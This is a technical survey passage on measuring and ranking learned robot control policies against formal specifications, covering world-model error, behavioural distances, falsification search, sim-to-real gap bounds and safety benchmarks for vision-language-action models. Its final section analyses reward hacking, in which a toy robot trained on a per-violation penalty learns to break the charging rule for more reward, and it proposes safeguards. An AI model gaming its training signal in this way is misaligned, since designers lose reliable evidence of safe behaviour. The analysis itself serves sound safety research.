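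A harder problem is that the local losses are averages over visited states. If a policy enters some region once in 10,000 steps, and distances between strings are at most 1, a model that is completely wrong about that region adds at most 0.0001 to L_P. Small losses therefore don't show that the model is accurate for a new policy that goes there often. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where every real reward is negative. A policy optimized in that model goes straight to the region.

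Merging states causes a related problem. In another of their examples, the agent reaches state s₂ with probability 1 − ε and s₃ with probability ε. The encoder gives both states the same string because they look alike under the old policy, which almost never takes the action that distinguishes them. That action gives a reward of 2 in s₂ but −2/ε in s₃. With ε = 0.01, a policy that always takes it gets an average reward of 0.99 · 2 − 0.01 · 200 = −0.02, even though the action gives a reward of 2 in 99 cases out of 100.

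Their remedy is to change the policy slowly. Each update must keep the ratio of every action's new probability to its old one between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action that the old policy took 1 per cent of the time can rise to at most 1.2 per cent, which leaves time to collect data about its consequences. They prove that such updates never make the policy worse if the states and actions are finite and the training data cover every state. They also bound the harm from an inaccurate model in larger environments. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or outperformed standard ones.

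This controls learning but does not tighten the bound on a finished policy. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes current estimates of the modelling error as conservative, and often static because they assume a fixed data distribution. The paper proposes updating them as the agent collects data and marking unexplored regions as uncertified. In its example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut through a warehouse, and its model wrongly predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The paper is a research agenda, with no experiments yet.

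### When a small estimation error changes the distance

The probabilities in a learned model are estimates, so a useful distance should barely change when they do. Without discounting, d_bis can fail this test badly. Fatmi and colleagues compare pairs of coins in which ε is a small error in the probability of tails:

| First chain | Second chain | Distance if ε = 0 | Distance if ε > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
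| Fair coin, tossed until tails | Tails with probability 1/2 + ε, tossed until tails | 0 | ε / (1/2 + ε) |
| Always heads | Tails with probability ε, tossed until tails | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin, tossed forever | Tails with probability 1/2 + ε, tossed forever | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, one coin never shows tails and the other eventually does with probability 1, however small ε is. In the third row, the long-run share of tails is 1/2 for one coin and 1/2 + ε for the other, so anyone who watches forever can tell them apart. Arbitrarily small changes to a chain can raise the distance abruptly in this way, but a small enough change to a given chain never lowers it abruptly.

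If tails stands for a collision, the second row matters most for learned policies. An engineer who sees no collision in 1,000 steps may estimate the collision probability per step as 0, but the data are also compatible with 0.001. If the true probability is 0.001, the real system is certain to collide eventually, even though the estimated system never does.

Discounting removes the jump. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the discounted distance in the second row is 0.09, and it falls to 0 as ε approaches 0. However, late collisions again add little to the distance.

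For the undiscounted distance, Fatmi and colleagues propose a stricter test of equivalence called robust probabilistic bisimilarity. Two states pass if some coupling keeps their labels equal at every step and brings both chains into the same state with probability 1. The pair in the first row passes when ε = 0, because both chains can move to the same final state when tails comes up. The other two pairs fail because their chains never have to reach the same state. They prove that if two states pass, small changes in the transition probabilities cause only small changes in their distance. An engineer can therefore use the test, which leaves the distance itself unchanged, to identify which zero distances to trust.

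Their algorithm takes time proportional to n⁶ in the worst case, where n is the number of states. They added it to PRISM, a widely used model checker for probabilistic systems, and compared it with PRISM's ordinary method for merging equivalent states:

| Model | States | After ordinary merging | After robust merging | Time for robust merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Retransmission Protocol, 64 chunks, 5 retransmissions | 5,192 | 16 | 2,765 | 1 min 43 s |
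| Crowds, the largest version completed | 111,294 | 81 | 38,770 | 49 min |

Ordinary merging took less than a second in both cases. The figures for the retransmission protocol are for one of the properties tested. Most of the reduction that ordinary merging achieves in these cases relies on equivalences that an error in the probabilities could destroy. In many other benchmarks, the two methods merged the same states.

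An engineer may also want to prove that a model is not close to the original. Any coupling gives an upper bound on d_bis, but a lower bound needs different evidence. Turkenburg, Beohar and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Witnesses for Lower Bounds on Behavioural Distances*, provide rules for building it up step by step:

1. Two states with different labels are at distance 1.
2. To compare states x and y with the same label, assign a number h between 0 and 1 to each state they can move to. The numbers of two such states may differ by no more than a distance already proved between them.
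3. The distance from x to y is then at least the difference between the average of h after x and its average after y.

Suppose x leads to a safe state with probability 1/2 and y with probability 2/5, and both otherwise lead to a crash. Safe and crashed states have different labels, so rule 1 puts them at distance 1, and h can be 1 for safe states and 0 for crashed ones. Then h averages 1/2 from x and 2/5 from y, so the distance between x and y is at least 1/10. Turkenburg and colleagues prove that the rules can prove every lower bound below the true distance and none above it. Each proof translates into a logical formula on which the two states differ by at least the proved amount, so the engineer learns which of the model's behaviours is wrong.

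The rules assume known probabilities. If the values 1/2 and 2/5 were estimated from 100 trials each, the difference of 0.1 would have a standard error of 0.07 and could easily be due to chance.

### Searching for a small change that breaks the policy

The second route needs only a simulator with adjustable parameters, such as friction or mass, and no model of the policy. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, define a policy's tolerance as the largest set of parameter settings under which every run satisfies the specification. Because this set can have any shape and the policy is a black box, they look for the failing setting closest to the normal one instead of computing the whole set. The distance between these two settings is the stability radius, with changes in the parameters as the perturbation.

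Their specifications use signal temporal logic, which expresses conditions on real-valued quantities over time and gives each run a robustness value. (This is unrelated to the robustness distance of Černý and colleagues.) In the CarRun task, a car has to stay between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. The robustness value is the smallest margin to any of these limits during the run. If the car gets no closer than 0.1 metres to a boundary and 0.3 metres per second to the speed limit, the value is 0.1. A negative value means a violation. The choice of units can distort the value, because a margin of 0.1 metres counts the same as a margin of 0.1 metres per second.

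The search for failing settings, which the researchers call tolerance falsification, has two layers:

1. The upper layer proposes a parameter setting.
2. The lower layer runs up to 100 simulations with that setting, varying the starting state or inputs to find the run with the lowest robustness value.
3. The upper layer uses this value and the setting's distance from normal to propose the next setting, up to 100 in all.

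Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples candidates around the best ones so far. Existing tools can search in a single layer by minimizing the sum of the distance and the robustness value. But then a large change that causes a severe violation can score better than a small change that barely causes one, even though the engineer wants the small change.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a heuristic for the upper layer. A policy tends to overfit to its training parameters, so they use cosine similarity to compare the worst run under the new parameters with the worst run under the normal ones. If the two runs point in different directions, the search continues towards the new setting. In CarRun, the normal turn multiplier is 20 and the normal speed multiplier is 0.5. The settings (16.566, 0.409) and (15.136, 0.447) have almost the same robustness value, 0.130 and 0.125. Their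 worst runs have similarities of 0.900 and 0.995 to the normal worst run, so the heuristic favours the first setting.

The table gives the smallest failing change that each search found in three runs. Each run had a budget of 10,000 simulations.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
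| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

Two layers did better than one wherever both gave a result, though they were only slightly better for the water tank. The heuristic improved results in four systems and worsened them in the last two.

Every number in the table is an upper bound on the stability radius. The CarRun policy fails at a distance of 0.156, even though the one-layer search found no failure below 0.191, and a better search might find one at 0.1. For the cruise control, the heuristic alone would have made the policy look 25 per cent more tolerant than the plain two-layer search did. The search with the "none found" result for LunarLander missed violations that the other two searches found at 0.026 and 0.020.

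The lower layer can also miss a failure at a setting it has tried. If one run in a hundred fails, 100 random runs contain no failure 37 per cent of the time. A guided search should do better, but it gives no guarantee. Under the definition, a single failing run counts as a violation, however unlikely it is. Zhang and colleagues leave probabilistic versions to future work.

The distances depend on how the engineer scales the parameters. The values published for the two CarRun settings are consistent with dividing changes in the turn multiplier by about 30 and changes in the speed multiplier by about 0.6:

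| Setting | Distance with scales 30 and 0.6 | Distance with scales 30 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (16.566, 0.409) | 0.190 | 0.137 |
| (15.136, 0.447) | 0.185 | 0.168 |

Doubling one scale changes which setting is closer to normal, so the scales should reflect how much each parameter is likely to vary in practice, for example its standard deviation across real vehicles. The results table cannot show whether the CarRun policy is more tolerant than the LunarLander policy, because each system has its own parameters and scales.

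Recent work on falsification mostly improves the search for a failing run in a fixed system, which is the lower layer's task. For instance, *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) searches, in its running example, for throttle and brake signals that make a car's automatic transmission violate a specification. A better falsifier could replace CMA-ES in the lower layer and reduce the upper bounds, but it would not turn them into guarantees.

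### From the simulator to the real system

A tolerance measured in a simulator covers only the changes that the simulator's parameters can express. The real system may differ in other ways, such as a motor delay that the simulator leaves out. One way to deal with this is to measure a model's error directly, as a function of the state and the action.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for a simple mathematical model f and a detailed simulator f̂ with random noise w. A simulation-gap function g bounds the difference between them after one step. For every state x, every input u and every component i of the state,

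| average over w of f̂ᵢ(x, u, w) − fᵢ(x, u) | ≤ gᵢ(x, u).

To find g, they choose sample states so that every state lies within distance r of a sample. They run the simulator many times from each sample with each input and compare the average result with the model. An optimization program then finds the smallest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the measured differences. Finally, they add one allowance for states between the samples, based on how fast f and f̂ can change, and another for the error in the averages.

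The controller must then satisfy the specification in the simple model under any disturbance of size up to g. This is the same kind of problem as finding a controller for the largest disturbance, except that the data determine the disturbance's size.

In the main test, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier version of the method, which ignored the simulator's noise, led to 44 collisions in 1,000 runs from one starting position. The new controller had none in 1,000. This result alone puts the probability of a collision from that starting position below 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

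Sangeerth and colleagues state the formal guarantee as 95.95 per cent, but their formula gives only about 57 per cent with the variances and sample sizes printed in the paper. The gap is also very large. The robot can move at most 0.01 units in one time step, while g allows a disturbance of about 0.11. If a disturbance of that size always pushed the robot the wrong way, no controller that acts at every step could guarantee to avoid obstacles. The absence of collisions is therefore better evidence that the controller works than the theorem is.

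The guarantee also covers only the average path. If a robot swerves left around an obstacle in half its runs and right in the other half, its average path goes straight through the obstacle although no run hits it. The average path may also run safely down the middle of a corridor while individual runs hit the walls.

For anyone who deploys a policy, the most important limit is that g measures the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, not between the simulator and a real robot. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, has the same limit. Both papers leave measurements on real systems to future work.

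Such measurements would still have to be combined with a tolerance, meaning a size of disturbance that the policy is known to withstand, measured in the same terms as the gap. A policy that works in the simulator is safe to transfer if the gap is smaller than this tolerance. Falsification finds only disturbances that make the policy fail. A gap larger than the smallest of these is a reason not to deploy the policy, but a smaller gap does not show that the policy is safe, because the search may have missed a smaller disturbance that also makes it fail.

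## Ranking learned policies by their distance from a specification

Suppose a robot may make at most two moves between charges. If a stands for a charge and b for a move, this is the rule S1, and the distances of the devices I1 to I5 apply to robots too. Suppose also that the robot delivers one parcel with every move, so its moves per step measure how useful it is. Most of the difficulties in ranking policies arise because S1 does not cover parcels.

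### Policies that break the rule

An untrained policy often acts at random. For example, it might move with probability q at each step and charge with probability 1 − q, regardless of what it did before.

The worst-case correctness distance does not depend on these probabilities, just as it did not for the valve that could stick open. Player 1 can force at most one cheat every three rounds, by outputting b forever, so the distance is 1/3 for every q strictly between 0 and 1.

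The probability of obeying the rule forever does not separate these policies either, because it is 0 for all of them. If we divide a run into blocks of three steps, each block consists of three moves, and so breaks the rule, with probability q³, independently of the other blocks. The probability that none of the first n blocks breaks the rule this way is (1 − q³)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows.

The expected error rate, which is how often Player 2 cheats on a typical run, does separate them. Player 2 follows S1 until a third b arrives and then cheats by going from state 2 back to state 0. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the long-run shares of steps that begin in each state of S1. The only way into state 1 is a move from state 0, and the only way into state 2 is a move from state 1, so

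p₁ = q · p₀  and  p₂ = q · p₁ = q² · p₀.

The three shares add up to 1, which gives p₀ = 1/(1 + q + q²). Player 2 cheats whenever the robot moves in state 2, so

expected error rate = q · p₂ = q³ / (1 + q + q²).

No other strategy for Player 2 does better, because cheating on every third b uses the fewest possible cheats, as it did against I4 and I5.

| Probability of a move, q | Worst-case distance | Probability of obeying forever | Expected error rate | Average steps to the first violation |
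|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.0009 | 1,110 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.071 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.269 | 3.7 |

As q approaches 1, the expected rate approaches 1/3, the worst-case value. The worst case is still the better measure if nobody knows the probabilities or an opponent can influence them.

If the specification leaves Player 2 choices, the engineer has to solve a Markov decision process to find the strategy that minimizes the average number of cheats against the random moves. Player 2 still can't see future moves, so the drinks machine's specification, which commits too early, also inflates the expected rate of cheating.

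### Policies that obey the rule

A robot that always charges and one that repeats the sequence move, move, charge both obey S1, so each has a correctness distance of 0.

The two robots also have equal robustness distances. The always-charging robot is I1, which has a distance of 1/3. Against the working robot, Player 2 can permit errors during both moves, because an error there only replaces a move with a charge. Player 2 must forbid an error at the charge, since it would produce a third move in a row. Player 2 therefore forbids errors in one round out of three, so the distance is again 1/3.

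The two robots do have different coverage distances, but the useless robot's is smaller. The always-charging robot's distance is 2/3, the same as I1's. Against the working robot, Player 1 repeats charge, charge, move, which S1 permits. The working robot does the opposite at every step, so Player 2 cheats in every round and the distance is 1.

A specification defines what a policy may do, and a good policy usually does only a small part of what is allowed. The working robot makes two moves in every three steps, the most that S1 allows in the long run. Its coverage distance would fall only if it could also move less often. Coverage is therefore a poor score for a policy meant to choose one good course of action, though it suits a component that must offer its users a range of behaviour.

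The two robots also differ greatly in how well they tolerate faults, even though their robustness distances are equal. The always-charging robot breaks the rule only after three faults in a row, while the working robot can break it after one. If each action is independently swapped for the other with probability 0.01, the always-charging robot becomes the random policy with q = 0.01 and makes about one error in a million steps, while the working robot makes about one in 300.

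*Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* points out that a system becomes more robust by omitting permitted behaviour in which a single error would be fatal. A robot that never moves, for example, omits all such behaviour.

### A procedure for ranking

These examples suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix the specification, the error model, the length of a run and the test environment before looking at any results, and use the same ones for every policy.
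2. Separate the policies that obey the specification from those that break it.
3. Order the violators by expected error rate if the probabilities are known or can be estimated, and otherwise by worst-case distance.
4. Order the compliant policies by tolerance, using the robustness distance or the stability radius.
5. Break ties by task reward.
6. Report an interval for every estimated number, and treat policies as tied if the data cannot separate them.

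The procedure ranks the five robots by the robustness distance and puts the two obedient ones first. They tie on tolerance, and the reward for deliveries breaks the tie in favor of the working robot. The random policies follow in the order q = 0.1, 0.5, 0.9.

The worst-case and robustness distances come from Černý and colleagues, who did not use them to rank learned policies. The expected error rate in step 3, the order of the steps and the use of reward as a tie-breaker are inferences from the charging robot. No published study has validated the procedure as a whole.

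Step 4 is the most fragile. If tolerance means the number of changed letters needed to break the rule, the always-charging robot scores 3 and the working robot scores 1, so the useless robot wins before the procedure compares rewards. A required minimum is safer than a strict order. The engineer decides how many faults a policy must survive, removes the policies that fall short, and ranks the rest by reward. If the requirement is two faults in a row, neither robot is satisfactory, because the working robot fails too easily and the always-charging robot delivers nothing. A robot that charges twice after each move would survive one fault but not two, so the engineer would have to accept even fewer deliveries or make the charger more reliable.

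Step 2 is hard for a policy known only from tests. The random policy with q = 0.1 completes a 1,000-step test without a violation 41 per cent of the time, and would then look compliant. If a policy passes n independent test runs, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in at most about 3/n of such runs. A policy that passes its tests therefore belongs in a group with no violation found, and only a proof on a model can move it into the compliant group.

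### How other scores order the same robots

In most work on learning from specifications, the formal goal is to maximize the probability that a run satisfies the specification. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) states the goal this way. The table compares the probability of satisfaction over 100-step runs with the distances and the task reward.

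| Policy | Worst-case distance | Expected error rate | Probability of obeying for 100 steps | Moves per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Move, move, charge | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Random, q = 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.0009 | 91.5% | 0.1 |
| Random, q = 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.071 | 0.03% | 0.5 |
| Random, q = 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.269 | almost 0 | 0.9 |
| Always move | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 |

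Over 100 steps, the satisfaction probability ranks the policies in the same order as the expected error rate, but it depends heavily on the length of the run. Over 10 steps, the three random policies satisfy the specification with probabilities of 99.3, 49.2 and 0.5 per cent. Over 10,000 steps, the best policy's probability falls to 0.012 per cent, and an ordinary test would record 0 for all three.

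The two measures can also rank robots in opposite orders. Suppose one robot makes three moves in a row when someone switches it on and then obeys the rule forever. Its satisfaction probability and long-run error rate are both 0. Another robot tosses a coin at the start. On heads it obeys forever, and on tails it only moves. Its satisfaction probability is 1/2 and its expected error rate is 1/6, so it ranks higher on satisfaction probability and lower on error rate. Satisfaction probability is the right measure if a single violation makes the whole run a failure, for instance if a robot with a flat battery is lost. The error rate is right if each violation does about the same harm and the robot can carry on afterwards.

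Signal temporal logic gives a third order. Let c be the number of moves since the last charge, and let the margin at each step be 2 − c. The robustness score of a run is its smallest margin, so it depends only on the longest streak of moves without a charge. The always-charging robot scores 2, the working robot scores 0, and the robots that make three and four moves per charge score −1 and −2. A robot that once makes five moves in a row and then obeys the rule forever scores −3, so it ranks below those last two robots, which break the rule in every cycle. Over an infinite run, the random policies all score minus infinity, because each of them eventually produces streaks of any length.

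Ranking by reward almost reverses the order in the table. The robot that always moves comes first, the random policy with q = 0.9 second, and the obedient working robot third. A large enough penalty for violations would change this, but the designer would have to choose the penalty.

### Published rankings of robot policies

Since late 2025, several groups have used temporal logic to compare learned robot policies against shared formal specifications, but none computes a simulation distance. Most of the policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

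*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It tested 18 policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and nine on RoboCasa-365, a simulated kitchen, with three policies tested on both. The specification has eight families of safety conditions in signal temporal logic, with limits drawn from safety standards, hardware data and similar references. For example, contact forces must stay within 200 newtons, and the robot must not tilt an object it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. Each condition applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt limit does not apply when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack.

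Task success was a poor guide to safety. Fifteen of the 18 LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of episodes, yet each of them broke a safety condition in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. π0.5 ranked ninth by success rate (96.6 per cent) and eleventh by safety (77.6 per cent), while InternVLA-M1, with almost the same success rate (96.4 per cent), tied for second on safety (81.5 per cent). In the kitchen, 38 to 56 per cent of each policy's successful runs were unsafe.

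Fan and colleagues also measure how serious the violations are. They divide the amount by which a run exceeds a limit by a fixed scale, and cap the result at 1. For contact force, the limit and the scale are both 200 newtons, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. Each run receives the score of its worst violation, and the Violation Severity Index is the average over all runs.

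OpenVLA-7B's rank depends heavily on the choice of score. Of the 18 policies, it has the lowest share of runs that are both successful and unsafe, 10.8 per cent, but this score excludes its many unsafe runs that fail at the task. A policy that never succeeded would score 0, the best possible value. On the severity index, OpenVLA-7B is third worst, with 0.174. Dividing the index by the share of unsafe runs gives an average severity of 0.77 per unsafe run, compared with 0.58 for VLA-Adapter, the policy with the best safety rate.

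Many adjacent positions in such a ranking are uncertain. Each LIBERO policy ran 800 episodes. If these were independent, the 95 per cent intervals for safety would be 74.6 to 80.4 per cent for π0.5 and 78.7 to 84.0 per cent for InternVLA-M1. The intervals overlap slightly, so the data only weakly support the order of these two. VLA-Adapter is half a percentage point ahead of InternVLA-M1, which is too small a difference to establish their order.

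#### What to count and what to divide by

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts violations in a way that comes closer to the expected error rate. It checks seven policies against ten rule templates, such as the rule that a robot must keep a stable grip on an object until releasing it. An ordinary monitor for such a rule gives no further information after the first violation, because nothing later can undo that violation. *SafeManip* therefore adds a recovery condition. Once the robot meets it, the monitor restarts and can record another violation, much as a cheat returns S1 to state 0.

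For each rule, they report the number of violations per triggered event and the number of time steps in violation per triggered event. A triggered event is an occasion when the rule applies, such as the start of a grasp. The first number corresponds to counting cheats under output modification, and the second to the error model that keeps counting until the violation ends.

Dividing by triggered events is fair to policies that attempt more and so face more dangerous situations, but it hides a real advantage of policies that avoid them. If the trigger for the charging robot is the completion of two moves in a row, the random policies break the rule in 10, 50 and 90 per cent of triggered events. The violation rate per event is nine times lower for q = 0.1 than for q = 0.9, but the error rate per step is about 300 times lower. An engineer who wants to know the total harm needs the rate per step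 or per completed task.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) measures cumulative safety cost and the time a robot spends at risk across 66 base scenarios. The weaker models it tests fail more dangerously, so a low success rate does not mean that a policy is harmless in the way the always-charging robot is.

#### Thresholds can reverse an order

*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that computes robustness scores while a policy runs in a simulator. In one task, a robot has to put two mugs on two plates. VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 runs and π0.5 in 45. The benchmark requires the centre of each mug to be within 30 millimetres of the centre of its plate, and π0.5's five failures all missed this threshold by less than 4 millimetres. Both mugs were on their plates every time, so a person would have counted 50 successes for each policy.

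Even without this inspection, the evidence for a difference was modest. Both policies started from the same 50 initial conditions and differed on five. If they were equally good, all five differences would favour the same policy one time in 16.

Another of their tasks, turning on a stove and putting a pot on it, contains a reversal. Mensah and Kress-Gazit first set a limit of 140 newtons on the force on the robot. They then allowed brief contacts above 140 newtons but none at or above 280. The table gives the share of successful runs that broke each limit.

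| Policy | Limit of 140 newtons | Limit that allows brief contacts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 of 49 (86%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| π0.5 | 47 of 50 (94%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are best ranked as tied under both limits. OpenVLA-OFT looks safer under the first and π0.5 under the second, but chance could easily produce differences this large.

When a test ends also matters. In the two-mug task, the benchmark stops as soon as the goal holds. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit let OpenVLA-OFT continue for one more second after each of its 47 successes, the goal held for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one of the other runs, the robot was still holding the mug and lifted it off the plate again.

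#### Averages and worst cases after retraining

Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, compared policies before and after retraining, with 100 runs of each. One policy drives a car in the video game *Mario Kart*. These are the results for two of its rules:

| Rule | Policy | Runs that obey | Average score | Average score of violating runs | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the track promptly | Before | 8% | −17.4 | −19 | −19 |
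| | After | 99% | 0.8 | −19 | −19 |
| Do not accelerate in a sharp turn | Before | 87% | −0.06 | −1.56 | −2.14 |
| | After | 95% | 0.55 | −2.13 | −2.14 |

Retraining did not improve the policy's worst score for staying on the track, although the policy now stays on it in 99 out of 100 runs. The worst score from 100 runs is also a poor estimate of the true worst case, and more runs can only lower that score.

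For the second rule, the average score of violating runs got worse after retraining even though the policy improved. The number of violating runs fell from 13 to five, and the sum of the violations fell from 20 to 11. An average over violating runs alone can therefore get worse when a policy eliminates its minor violations.

Sakano and colleagues combine the scores for several rules into one weighted safety score, which designers can use to compare candidate policies. They point out that the scores are not calibrated across rules. The worst score is −19 for leaving the track but only −0.03 for a rule about how sharply a small wheeled robot turns, so the weights have to convert units as well as express priorities. The fixed scales of Fan and colleagues are one way to address this, though they do not ensure that violations with equal scores are equally harmful.

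Graded scores can reduce the number of runs needed to compare policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential test, which checks the evidence as runs come in and stops once it is strong enough. The test works with success-or-failure results, partial credit and continuous scores. It needed up to 70 per cent fewer runs than standard tests with a fixed number of runs, and graded measures of progress separated policies sooner than success rates did. A robustness score or an error count could serve as the graded measure.

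### When the distance becomes the training target

A distance that ranks policies can also be used to train them. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, point out that a yes-or-no verdict at the end of each run gives a learner very little information. A charging robot that starts with q = 0.5 obeys S1 for 100 steps in about one run out of 3,800. All other runs receive the same verdict, whether they contain one violation or ten. With the number of cheats, by contrast, the learner can tell at once that moving less often helps.

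The robustness score of signal temporal logic already serves as a distance for ranking learned policies. *TGPO* (2025) compares its own method with three that train directly on the score, using it as a reward, as the fitness measure in an evolutionary search, or through its gradient. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tests two versions of a method based on reward machines, which are automata that track progress through a task and issue rewards. One version uses the robustness score and the other uses only discrete progress. Both satisfy the specification at nearly the same rate, but the version that uses the score generally does so by a larger margin. When a method is trained on the same score used to rank it, some of its lead on that score is to be expected.

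If the distance is the only target, the charging robot learns to do nothing but charge, because the expected error rate falls to 0 as q falls to 0. The policy also needs the number of moves since the last charge as an input. Without it, a policy with a fixed q obeys S1 only if q = 0. The usual remedy is to give the policy the current state of an automaton for the specification. Brozovich and colleagues replace the automaton, which can be enormous, with a network that learns to predict whether the run will satisfy the specification.

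Adding a reward for useful work prevents inactivity but lets the robot exploit the error model. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each move and loses w for each cheat. In state 2 of S1, it can charge and earn 0, or move and earn 1 − w. Under output modification, both actions lead back to state 0. If w is less than 1, the best policy is therefore never to charge, which earns 1 − w/3 per step, more than the 2/3 earned by the obedient working robot.

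A learner can reach this policy gradually. With w = 0.9, a robot earns 0.525 per step if it makes three moves per charge, 0.62 if it makes four and 0.683 if it makes five. Each extra move raises the reward and lengthens the violation. At five moves, the robot already earns more than the obedient robot.

Under the error model that keeps counting, a robot that never charges loses w in almost every step and earns 1 − w, so obedience is better when w exceeds 1/3. For any w between 1/3 and 1, this model trains an obedient robot, while the other error model trains one that never charges. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking, in which a learner earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, among the reasons to use formal specifications, but turning the specification into a penalty per error brings the problem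 back.

One safeguard is to train with one error model and evaluate with another. The robot that never charges has an error rate of 1/3 under output modification but 1 under the model that keeps counting, so the second score reveals what it has learned. Another safeguard is to keep some rules out of training. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 further on one group of LIBERO tasks, using their benchmark's safety verdicts to show it which runs to prefer. Its safety rate rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, averaged over three training runs. The same rules supplied the training signal and the final score, so the gain is not evidence about hazards that the rules leave out.

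Designers sometimes train on a stricter specification than the one they care about. Ambadkar and colleagues automate this. When a policy fails to learn, their method narrows the target regions, enlarges the forbidden ones or adds intermediate goals, so that every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. In one of their examples, the original specification lets the agent pass through a region containing a trap it cannot escape, and the refined one excludes the trap.

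Tightening the specification is sound for training, but the final ranking should use the original specification. Suppose a designer tightens S1 to allow only one move between charges. The robot that repeats move, move, charge is then at distance 1/3 from the new rule, while a robot that alternates between moving and charging is at distance 0 and would rank first. Yet both robots obey the original rule, and the alternating robot delivers a quarter fewer parcels.
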